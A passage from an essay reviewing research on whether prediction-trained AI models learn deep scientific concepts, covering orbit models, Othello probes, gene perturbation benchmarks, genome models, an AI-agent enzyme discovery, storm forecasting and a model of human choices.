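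Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained weights. They read physical quantities from the model's internal activity with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum, and kept the probe's weights the same at every moment so that it could not compute the physics itself. This recovered the inverse-square dependence of gravity on distance. Across their tests on orbits and fluids, such readings could have a correlation above 0.90 with the true quantity, while fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. In the orbit model, they found that fine-tuning had made the deeper layers discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This may explain why three of the five nonsense formulas contain a mass but no distance.

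Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, networks that had failed to learn to predict the explosion still seemed to represent its internal energy after researchers fine-tuned them, evidently because the fine-tuning itself had taught them that quantity.

This is a serious objection to the claim that the orbit model had learned nothing about forces. It is less damaging to the more practical claim that a network can contain information about a concept in a form that ordinary further training does not build on. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of forces, it did not use what it had learned about distance to generalize from them. A physicist who learns about forces does not forget about distances. But fine-tuning is a crude way to put a concept to use, and a gentler method might do better.

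### Two past positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure, starting with how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and the model treated every bin as a separate word. Each word has an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that starts out random. The model therefore starts with no information that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, and it has to learn the geometry of space from scratch.

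The model learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a weighted sum to read positions from the trained embeddings and reached an R² of 0.86, with a circular orbit coming out as four fuzzy clouds. The model must have kept finer information in a more complicated form, or it could not have predicted so well. Still, gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from a poor map of positions.

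More data helps, but slowly. On a simpler problem, a point swinging back and forth along a line, the remaining error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins gives a better map but coarser predictions.

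Liu and colleagues avoided this trade-off by giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well than bins because each predicted position becomes an input to the next prediction. Small errors therefore build up until the planet falls into the star or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which helped the model recover from its own errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins for every dataset size they tried.

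The model now had a perfect map and predicted well, but its internal activity still gave the forces only approximately. What finally made the difference was how many past positions it could use:

| Past positions available | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the ellipse | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

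The reason lies in the form of Newton's laws. Over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. Only the last term involves gravity, because it contains the acceleration, which is the force per unit of the planet's mass. A model that receives two positions therefore has little to work out except the gravitational force. A model that receives 100 positions can instead work out which ellipse they lie on and continue along it. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

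### The better forecaster had the shallower concept

The Keplerian model makes better long forecasts because it can average out noise. Suppose an object moves in a straight line at a steady speed, and each recorded position contains a small random error. Estimating the speed from two neighbouring positions gives an error about 400 times as large as fitting a line to 100 consecutive positions. The resulting error in the predicted position grows with every step of the forecast. Although Newton's law is exact, a forecast based on it is only as accurate as the estimate of the planet's current motion.

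This is the most important result of the two orbit studies. A team that tried several designs and kept the best long-range forecaster would have discarded the model that represented the forces. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model.

The result also depends on both studies leaving out the attraction between planets, which makes every orbit a perfect ellipse and Kepler's description always correct. Real planets do attract one another, and in the 1840s astronomers used small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where to look for Neptune. A program that only fits ellipses could not have explained these irregularities, but one that calculates forces could have traced them to another planet. With enough such cases in the data, accurate prediction might well have favoured Newton's laws.

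### Data, design or goal

The data were sufficient to find the forces. Any three successive positions reveal a planet's acceleration, and Liu and colleagues got their Newtonian model by shortening its memory, without adding any data. A learner can therefore miss a law even when the data identify it. Sceptics who blame the data may still be right about cells and economies, where variables rarely change separately.

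The record gave the models no reason to prefer forces to ellipses. Optimists expect a learner to favor general laws when it has to cover many kinds of data. These models had only one kind, so optimists can fairly say that their theory wasn't properly tested. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, suggest a better test, in which one network has to predict both the paths of planets and the bending of light by gravity. It might then need a theory that covers both.

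The design of the model also mattered, which is harder for the optimists to explain. Smooth space and short memory are very general assumptions, so one could count them as part of a general-purpose method. But Liu and colleagues tried a memory of two because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two past positions. Researchers who did not know the law would have had no reason to stop at two, and the forecasts would have given them a reason to go higher. A short memory could also do harm in a domain with many latent variables, where a long history may be the only clue to what the record leaves out. For example, a week of electricity meter readings might show that a family is on holiday when a single reading would not.

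The training goal is the explanation that best fits Zahavy's argument that a learner with almost no prediction error left has little reason to look for a deeper theory. The Keplerian model is a small example of this, but it doesn't show that the model was unable to represent forces, since the same kind of network did so when ellipses became harder to use.

Rewarding success at a task instead of prediction does not solve the problem either. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied three systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart that has to balance a pole. Each system has an internal model of how the machine responds to its actions. The researchers gave each model a series of actions and compared its forecast with what happened. Two of the systems, working from camera images, earned high rewards even when their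 forecasts went wrong within a few steps. For one of them, the researchers removed the parts trained to earn rewards and planned with the internal model alone. Its performance on the cart and on a pendulum then dropped sharply, because the removed parts had been making up for a poor model.

### Finding only what one looks for

Internò et al. and Liu et al. both trained their probes on correct values of the quantity they wanted to find. They had these values because they could use Newton's law to calculate the force at every moment. An astronomer in 1620 with the same two-position model could not have trained a probe for force, and would have had accurate forecasts but no explanation of the numbers inside the model. Liu et al. acknowledge this limit and suggest adding a program that searches a network's internal activity for simple relationships that were not specified in advance.

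Probes can also miss a fault. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to an internal model's rule for how the world changes, but left its description of the current situation intact. The probes still recovered the situation perfectly, while the system's performance fell. A network may therefore represent the current situation correctly but misrepresent what will happen next.

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Freeborn recounts that in 2023 Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. Their probes could still read the contents of a square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of about 2 per cent. When the researchers altered that activity so that the probe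 read a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even if no real game could have produced it. This is good evidence that the model was using a representation of the board.

At first, only fairly complex probes could read the board state from the model. Nanda later showed that simple linear probes also work if they are trained to distinguish "mine" from "theirs" instead of black from white. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move matters more than its colour. The researchers had looked for the right information in the wrong terms, even though they knew exactly what an Othello board contains.

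Vafa and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about Othello with their own probe. They took game openings in which different orders of play lead to the same board, and gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. If the model relies on the board, a copy of it should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same position. The transformer scored 0.703 on this test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, but an untrained network scored 0.708. Training on Othello also made the transformer worse at giving different answers for different boards. It scored 0.624, while the untrained network scored 0.843.

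The model was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. When another type of network was fine-tuned to reproduce the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. Since the original training only rewarded predicting moves, two boards with the same legal moves were nearly interchangeable.

These findings are more compatible than they seem. If a probe misreads 2 per cent of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about 27 per cent of the time. A useful map of the board can therefore coexist with many errors about whole boards. Other results from Vafa and colleagues suggest that training taught the transformer something about the board. When they fine-tuned it to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for an untrained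 network.

Research on the Manhattan taxi models followed a similar course. Researchers first found an incoherent map in the output, then later found a good map inside the most accurate model. In both cases the first conclusion depended on the method. Tests of a network's internals have tended to find more structure than tests of its behaviour, but they provide less evidence about whether the network can use that structure to do anything new.

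### Whether good predictions come from tidy parts

Kumar and colleagues, who compared the two networks that drew a skull, have a general theory of what ordinary training does to concepts, called the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the information behind one idea is split into disconnected pieces, so the network in effect learns the same thing several times. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. For example, a network that draws faces would be fractured if it handled the left and right eyes separately, and entangled if making the eyes larger also changed the hair.

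*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) connects the hypothesis to the shop ledger problem, but here the confusion is inside the network. Two representations can give the same predictions for all the observed data but different predictions for interventions, so training gives no reason to prefer the tidier one.

However, ordinary training can favour representations with a separate part for each underlying process, even if it isn't designed to produce them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers to predict sequences generated by several separate hidden processes. Representing each process on its own can save a lot of space. For example, three dials with ten positions each have 1,000 joint settings but only 30 separate positions. The transformers did split their representations by process, even when they had plenty of room to store all the combinations.

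But the sequences in that study came from separate parts. In a densely interlinked domain, the parts are harder to separate, and doing so may save less. Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis may be true of photographs but not of dials. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) agrees with them and proposes adding a second error to the training, which is small when a network's internal patterns are regular, like those in the Picbreeder network. The need for this addition suggests that prediction may not be enough.

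### Programs that look for equations

An older approach makes the program produce a formula, so there is no need to interpret a network's internal activity. BACON, from the late 1970s, rediscovered Kepler's third law from a table of the planets' distances and orbital periods. It searched for a combination of the columns that stayed constant, and found that the square of the period divided by the cube of the distance is the same for every planet. Later systems include Eureqa and SINDy. AI Feynman, from 2020, recovered equations that appear in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, using features that physical laws often have, such as symmetry and consistent units.

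These programs find real laws, but the old objection that people have already organised the data applies to them. BACON received a table with columns for distance and period, whereas Tycho Brahe recorded angles in the sky and Kepler had to work out the distances. Vafa and colleagues mention a network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion, including "force equals mass times acceleration", so it only had to find how the force depends on distance and mass.

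Freeborn shows how much such help can matter by training two small networks on Brahe's observations of Mars. The first fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. It reproduced the observations, including the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but contained no orbit. The second was restricted to elliptical orbits around the Sun. It got the length of the Martian year right to within a tenth of a day and put the orbit's eccentricity at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093 (eccentricity measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle). Freeborn grants that the second network began with some of Kepler's insight, but points out that Kepler didn't search through all possible curves either.

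Language models could bring in such assumptions from their training text. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), a language model chooses which variables and mathematical operations an equation-finding program should try. Its instructions include what each variable means, so it can draw on what people have written about similar quantities. That should speed up the search, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a concept came from the data or from the literature.

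Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, tried to remove this advantage. He simulated 30 years of daily observations of a Mars-like planet, more precise than Brahe's, and gave them to ChatGPT Pro labelled as readings from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes the model had come close to a description in which the planet circles the Sun and the Sun circles the observer. It kept adding circles to improve the fit, as Ptolemy's followers had done, and never tried ellipses. When Panchekha revealed the answer, the model agreed that the data supported it. This was one informal run, the false label may have misled the model, and today's models are considerably stronger. It still illustrates how a flexible family of curves can keep a learner from looking for a better one.

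*Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026) argues that fitting equations to one fixed dataset is unlikely to produce new concepts. Several equations often fit equally well, so the paper recommends choosing the next observation to distinguish between them. It also argues that a new concept usually appears when the same mathematical structure is found in several situations. Newton's law of gravity fits this description, since the fall of an apple and the orbit of the Moon led to the same law.

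### The move away from explicit laws

Shalyt and colleagues think that AI in physics is moving further away from underlying laws. They see the history of physics as a rough progression from repeating cycles to equations like Kepler's and then to general principles like Newton's. The best-known AI work has moved in the opposite direction, from early programs like BACON, which produced equations, to recent successes such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, which make accurate predictions without producing any equations.

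The paper presents this as a broad trend, not a law of progress. Its examples are the most visible achievements, and researchers still build programs that find equations. It attributes the change mainly to incentives. A better weather forecast is useful immediately, even if nobody understands the model behind it. Large networks trained on large datasets have also tended to beat systems that rely on human theory. So the trend reflects what people have asked AI to do more than what it could do.

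As of July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no case in which an AI had successfully introduced a new physical principle or mathematical framework. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which new ideas are worth years of work, rather than to a lack of creativity. They think new ideas are easy to produce but, like Benson-Tilsen, that models have little text from which to learn that judgment.

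They also warn against assuming that a simple law always exists. Physicists can often study events on very different scales separately, which has helped their field. An engineer, for example, can design a bridge without thinking about quarks. In much of chemistry and biology, the scales affect one another, and an accurate predictor with no simple explanation may be the best anyone can get. The lack of a neat formula for protein folding may mean that AlphaFold missed one, or that none exists.

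### Why a patchwork can last

Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis" holds that neural networks often capture real regularities, and so understand something, but that their understanding tends to consist of many local rules instead of a few general principles. For example, a study that Freeborn cites found that language models add and multiply using rules of thumb that each work for some numbers, rather than memorising the answers or following the general method. On this account, a network's internal variables also need not match the natural variables of the domain.

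According to Freeborn, patchworks are common for three reasons. Large networks have enough capacity to hold them. Training improves a network in small steps, so the network tends to find useful local rules before a general one. And once the local rules work well, little error remains to drive further learning. Freeborn notes that people have patchy knowledge too. Most of us, for example, can catch a ball without knowing any mechanics.

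Further training can replace a patchwork with a rule. Freeborn trained a small transformer to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The network trained on 60 per cent of all possible pairs and soon got nearly all of them right, but it did badly on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly rose to almost 100 per cent, which researchers call "grokking". By then, the network's scores for the possible answers followed a simple wave-like pattern that matches the structure of the rule.

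Two things made this possible. First, the training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions. In earlier experiments of this kind, networks trained without it went on memorising indefinitely. Second, the problem had a simple rule that the network could represent. Optimists can take some encouragement from the role of weight decay, since it is a general-purpose method that contains no knowledge of arithmetic.

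It is less clear that a penalty on complexity would have led from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's laws. The model that fitted ellipses already described every orbit in its data compactly and accurately, so the penalty would have done little to favor a different description.

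## Whether models find the structure of cells, genomes, storms and behaviour

Vafa and colleagues could check their orbit model against Newton's law, but biologists have no comparable law of the cell. Researchers in messier domains usually change something in the world, or leave one kind of case out of the training data, and see whether a model's predictions still hold.

### Predicting what a gene does

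Nearly all the cells in a body have the same genes but use them to different degrees. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and biologists measure the gene's activity, or expression, by counting the copies. Cell atlases record the expression of thousands of genes in each of millions of cells, and several teams have trained foundation models on them. The cells in an atlas differ mainly in type, tissue and donor. Genes that serve the same process tend to become more or less active together, so an atlas has much the same weakness as the shop's ledger.

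A drug developer needs to know what happens to the rest of the cell when a drug turns one gene up or down. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested how well five foundation models and two other deep-learning models predict these effects. They used data from an existing experiment on leukaemia cells, which turned up 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then had them predict gene expression for the other 62 pairs. They did this for five random splits of the pairs.

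For comparison, they used a baseline that just adds up the separate effects of genes A and B:

prediction = (expression after A) + (expression after B) − (expression in untreated cells)

If a third gene has an expression level of 5 in untreated cells, 7 after A and 6 after B, the baseline predicts 8 for the pair. The baseline uses no data from pairs, but every model made substantially larger errors.

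Addition works well because most effects do combine this way. The researchers found a clear departure from it in only 5,035 of 124,000 cases (about 4 per cent). Knowledge of how genes work together should help in exactly these cases, which the additive baseline misses by definition. The models did no better at finding them than a baseline which assumes that nothing in the cell changes. That baseline can find some of them because, when A and B both raise a gene strongly, "no change" is far below their sum. It therefore counts as a prediction that the combined effect will fall short, which is the most common departure. The models rarely predicted that two changes would do more together than their sum, and correct predictions of this kind were even rarer. For most genes, three of the models gave the same prediction whichever pair the biologists had changed.

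In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of turning down a gene that nobody had changed in the training data. What they had learned from the atlases should have helped most here. The comparison was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is the table of results, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each changed gene. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P does the same for each changed gene, W is a ten-by-ten table of weights, and b is each measured gene's average over all the changes. No deep model consistently beat this linear model, or even predicting b alone.

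Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then set G to the gene descriptions that two foundation models had learned from atlases. The resulting model beat the plain average but did not consistently beat the linear model that used only the training data. The method that consistently performed best took its P from experiments that had changed genes in a different cell line.

A linear method was enough to find a reusable summary, though the data came from a record of interventions. Ten numbers learned from one kind of cell helped predict what would happen in another. A biologist could not use these numbers as concepts, because rotating them changes none of the predictions, as with the pupils' verbal and numerical abilities. Earlier experiments of the same type also resemble the test much more closely than an atlas does, which may explain part of their advantage.

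### Whether the scores hid what the models knew

Defenders of the deep models blame the scoring. *PerturBench* (2024) criticises several benchmarks, including this one, for using only the average squared error, which may miss important aspects of performance.

A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose a change affects 20 of 1,000 measured genes by one unit each, and random noise adds an average squared error of 0.09 per gene. A forecast of no change has a total squared error of 20 + 90 = 110, while a perfect forecast has 90. A model that predicts all 20 effects but adds an error of 0.15 to its forecast for every gene has a total of 1,000 × (0.09 + 0.0225) = 112.5, which is worse than forecasting no change.

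Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues partly addressed this in the published version of the benchmark. They also scored the models on the correlation between predicted and observed changes, and on only the genes that changed most, and the overall result was the same. However, their four datasets all came from laboratory cell lines, which can behave differently from healthy tissue.

In a more thorough reply in 2025, Henry Miller and colleagues tested whether each measure could distinguish a very good prediction from a useless one. Many common measures could barely do so, but deep models beat uninformative baselines, such as the average, on the measures that could. This is good evidence that the models have learned something about individual genes. But an average is easy to beat, and beating it does not show that the models have learned more than a linear method can extract from the same experiments.

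Scores can also overstate what a model has learned. Many different changes put a cell under similar stress, so the average response to all of them predicts the response to any one fairly well. *Systema* found that such averages performed comparably to established deep models across ten datasets. A model could therefore score well by learning how cells generally respond to interference, without learning what any particular gene does.

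Simple methods still do well. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, found a simple method that beat the best deep models available to them. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* extends the finding to a related task, predicting how one group of cells will respond to a stimulus from the responses of other groups. A review of the field, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, still treats the question as open, because foundation models do better on some of the newer measures. It advises choosing a measure to suit the intended use. That seems right, because someone looking for a drug target, for example, needs to know which 20 of 1,000 genes change and can tolerate small errors in the rest.

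The most encouraging evidence that data alone can teach deep concepts comes from a model that learned from interventions. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* pools the results of many drug and genetic experiments and trains one network to predict them. The network learned a map that places drugs that block a protein close to genetic changes that turn down that protein's gene. A chemist could use this map to guess how an unfamiliar drug works, which goes beyond predicting the next experimental result.

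### What a genome records

DNA is a passive record too, but models have found more structure in it. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and the chipmaker Nvidia, was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and RNA from over 128,000 genomes, according to Drug Discovery News. It learned to predict the next letter, and it can complete a gene from its beginning. The result sometimes matches a gene found in nature and sometimes differs from anything evolution has produced (Stanford University, 2025).

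A model can predict the letters of a genome better if it detects where the genes are. Cells read most genes in groups of three letters, and each group stands for one of the building blocks of a protein. Several groups often stand for the same block and differ only in the third letter, so inside a gene the third letter of each group varies more than the other two. A model can use this pattern by tracking whether it is inside a gene and its position in the group of three.

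Evo 2's developers worked with Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, to find out what the model had learned. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a list of thousands. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the patterns should mean. The researchers then checked which stretches of DNA activated each pattern. Some patterns responded to the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps in its RNA and the parts it cuts out. Others responded to DNA that codes for a spiral section of a protein, or to viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome.

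Another property of the pattern for viral DNA recalls the history of CRISPR. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed odd, evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of a bacterium and did not know what they were for. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and others found that the "spacers" between such repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and Mojica proposed that the repeats belonged to an immune system that records past infections. Two years later, researchers at the food company Danisco exposed yoghurt bacteria to viruses and found that the survivors had gained matching spacers. Adding or removing spacers changed which viruses the bacteria could resist.

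Evo 2's pattern for viral DNA also responds to these spacers, so the model learned the association that Mojica noticed from unlabelled sequences. But spacers are pieces of viral DNA, and the pattern may respond to them only because they look like other viral DNA. The concept of an immune memory explains why the pieces are there and implies that a bacterium should gain a new one after surviving an infection. The pattern's response to spacers does not show that Evo 2 represents this concept.

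Evolution probably explains why a passive record of DNA is so informative. Mutations often change a single letter, and natural selection tends to remove the ones that break something. Comparing related genomes therefore shows which letters can change safely, almost as if someone had tested each change separately. A model that only predicts letters can also help to identify mutations that cause disease, because it gives a low probability to changes that have rarely survived natural selection. A cell atlas contains no comparable series of small, separate changes.

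Still, researchers could name the patterns only because biologists had already labelled genes, spirals and viruses in the same genomes. A pattern that matched no existing label would be hard to tell from a statistical accident. Most of the autoencoder's patterns also pass only the first of Freiesleben's two tests. They become active when the concept applies, but this does not show that Evo 2 relies on them.

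### An enzyme system that nobody could explain

A language model can instead read DNA as a biologist would. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its AI agents, given only high-level direction by its scientists, had found a previously undescribed system in viruses that infect bacteria.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search by AI agents for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents started from a single brief and could open new tasks. In each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to the human scientists.

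An agent found the system during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, it remarked that a repeat was visible "by eye". To follow this up, it worked out how many copies there were, checked whether any known system looked similar and went through published papers. The system consists of the enzyme's gene, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a repeat.

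Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that a conventional search program would have missed this, because such programs sort DNA by features chosen in advance. They traced the agent's remark to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. This part fits the optimists' view well. A repeated stretch is easy to predict from its earlier copies, so any model trained on prediction benefits from noticing repeats. Here the same ability led to a finding nobody had asked for.

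As of mid-October 2026, nobody knew what the system did. In data from one infection, the array produced up to 8 per cent of the virus's RNA, which suggests that the virus uses it. But the researchers had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on this RNA. CRISPR was at a similar stage in 1987, when its repeats had been reported but their function was unknown. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, one biologist objected in a widely shared post that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does.

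Biologists also dispute how much of the discovery was Claude's. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, had kept drafts and analyses of such systems in a private Claude account. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he told CNN that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) dates the rival research back to 2022. A New York Times report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), raised the possibility that Claude had learned from the Copenhagen team's chats. Anthropic denies this. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic understates how much people's knowledge and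 guidance shaped the search.

*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN article (Hunt, 2026), also has comments from other scientists, including Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin. He pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that AI systems like Claude do grunt work well when experts direct them.

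The brief contained some of that expertise. Biologists already knew that reverse transcriptases in bacteria often come with partner proteins and unusual RNAs, so the team sent the agents to a promising place. The agents seem to have noticed the repeats themselves, since the session records show one of them recognising the repeats as it read the DNA. If the Copenhagen team found the same system independently, that would make the pattern more credible and Claude's contribution less original, but it would not show that Claude was unable to find the system.

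The case is weak evidence about what data alone can teach, whoever deserves the credit. Claude had learned from biologists' writings what a reverse transcriptase is and why repeats beside one are interesting. It applied those concepts to DNA that nobody had examined closely, and it has not yet produced a new concept that would explain what it found.

### Storms stronger than any in the record

In biology, it is hard to know which examples a model's training data effectively covers. Weather researchers can control this better by removing storms from the training data.

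AI models forecast ordinary weather very well with little built-in science. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes a set of 32 networks that predicted four quantities, such as the temperature near the ground, across the globe. The networks received the values of these quantities at two earlier times and some information about terrain and sunlight. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading physics-based model, and later networks have beaten such models.

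In a 2025 paper in PNAS, Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether a model of this kind can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, which takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state a few hours later. Its training record, covering 1979 to 2015, combines weather observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps. They trained one copy on the full record and another on a version without any tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. For other copies, they removed these storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then used each copy to forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest on the scale, from 2018 to 2023.

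All the copies forecast the world's weather about equally well. But the copy trained without strong storms anywhere badly underestimated how strong the Category 5 storms would get, although it predicted that they would develop. It had trained on many weaker cyclones, which obey the same physics, but did not extrapolate from them.

The copies whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did better. They showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, evidently because they had learned about such storms from other oceans. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, since the input contains many clues to location and the model could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

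After the researchers delete strong Atlantic storms from the record, it still contains weak storms in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, and strong ones in the Pacific. A learner can therefore work out the effect of strength separately from that of place, and combine the two to predict strong Atlantic storms, which it has never seen. FourCastNet did this to some extent, so it has a summary of strong storms that it can reuse in a new place. It lacks a rule that extends from weak storms to strong ones. When the researchers delete every strong storm, the record has no examples above Category 2, so a rule that storms stop strengthening there fits it as well as the laws of physics do.

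Deleting the stronger storms may make the test slightly harder than one using a natural record. A real record of weak storms might include a few that came close to a higher category, which would give the model some evidence that stronger storms are possible. The edited record leaves out every storm that crossed the line, so it gives the model consistent evidence for a limit on storm strength that does not exist. FourCastNet is also an early model. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to newer models that learn in a similar way, but they tested only FourCastNet.

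A physics-based model doesn't need past examples of Category 5 storms to forecast one, because its equations for air, heat and moisture apply at any wind speed. This is the practical value of a deep concept in weather forecasting, and the global accuracy scores didn't show that FourCastNet lacked such a concept.

### Ten million human choices

Psychologists have an advantage over people who study economies because they can run the same experiment on thousands of volunteers and vary one thing at a time. In a 2025 Nature paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a model trained on 160 such experiments described in ordinary language. The data contain more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In some experiments people gambled on machines with unknown payouts, and in others they memorised items or chose between products.

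The researchers built Centaur by adding a small set of weights to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model, and training them to predict each person's next choice. Averaged over the experiments, Centaur's error corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64 per cent. The equivalent figure was about 57 per cent for specialised models that psychologists had written for particular tasks, and about 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It could also predict choices after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story or an additional option.

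Llama, a language model with no special training in psychology, performed nearly as well as models that psychologists had designed for the task, so text alone had taught it a good deal about how people choose. It may have picked up its concepts from psychologists, since their experiments and theories appear in its training text.

Critics doubt that Centaur has captured much about the mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues tested its short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. It had learned to predict choices in the experiments it was trained on without learning the memory limit that shapes many of those choices. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in several tasks with an instruction to always choose the same answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur still predicted the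 original participants' choices fairly well, which suggests that it relied heavily on patterns in the sequence of answers, such as a habit of repeating whichever choice had just been rewarded.

A theory of memory is useful because it applies to tasks that nobody has tried yet, so Centaur's lack of training on such odd tasks does not excuse its failure. The failure is also a problem for sceptics who blame only passive records, because Centaur's data are full of deliberate interventions, such as changes to payoffs, delays and instructions. The model still learned shortcuts where they predicted well enough.

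Binz and colleagues did use Centaur to arrive at a theory that people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that several experts had rated, and some experts were more reliable than others. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It proposed that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. The researchers then looked for choices where this rule failed although Centaur succeeded. In effect, they ranked the choices by

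(error of the rule) − (error of Centaur)

A choice that both Centaur and the rule predict badly may be random, but if only the rule predicts it badly, the choice was predictable and the rule has missed something. In the second kind of case, people sometimes followed the best expert even against the majority, so the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two considerations. The new rule predicted about as well as Centaur.

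Psychologists had studied both strategies, counting reasons and following the best one, for decades, and people rather than Centaur made the final change. But the method shows how a predictor that nobody can interpret may help people improve a concept, by showing which of a theory's failures are worth explaining.

Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar took the opposite approach and made their networks small enough to interpret. They trained networks with only one to four internal units on the choices of people and animals in simple learning tasks. The networks predicted choices better than standard models of similar complexity. With so few variables, the researchers could plot how each one changed after a reward and describe the strategy. However, the tasks were simple, and networks this small could not capture most human behaviour.

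### The quarrel in neuroscience

Neuroscientists disagree about whether they need theories that people can understand. The Transmitter contrasts new AI models of the brain with the equations of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, which describe a nerve impulse with four variables. The equations predict the shape of the impulse and explain it by the flow of sodium into the cell and potassium out. Newer models, trained on recordings of many neurons, may predict neural activity well but leave scientists understanding neither the brain nor the model. One team has trained a sparse autoencoder on such a model to look for features that people can understand.

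The magazine argues that understanding transfers in a way that prediction does not. For example, a psychological model of decisions, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, later helped to explain the activity of single neurons. The magazine also acknowledges the opposing argument that governments spend far more on science than on the arts because they want treatments, and that a patient whose seizures stop will not mind that nobody can explain why.

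Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that in practice scientists often have to trade one for the other. Her main example is the decoder, a program that turns activity in the brain's motor area into the movement of a cursor or a robotic arm. An early decoder from 1986 assumed that each neuron has a favourite direction θᵢ and that, for a movement in direction θ, its firing rate is

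rate = baseline + k · cos(θ − θᵢ)

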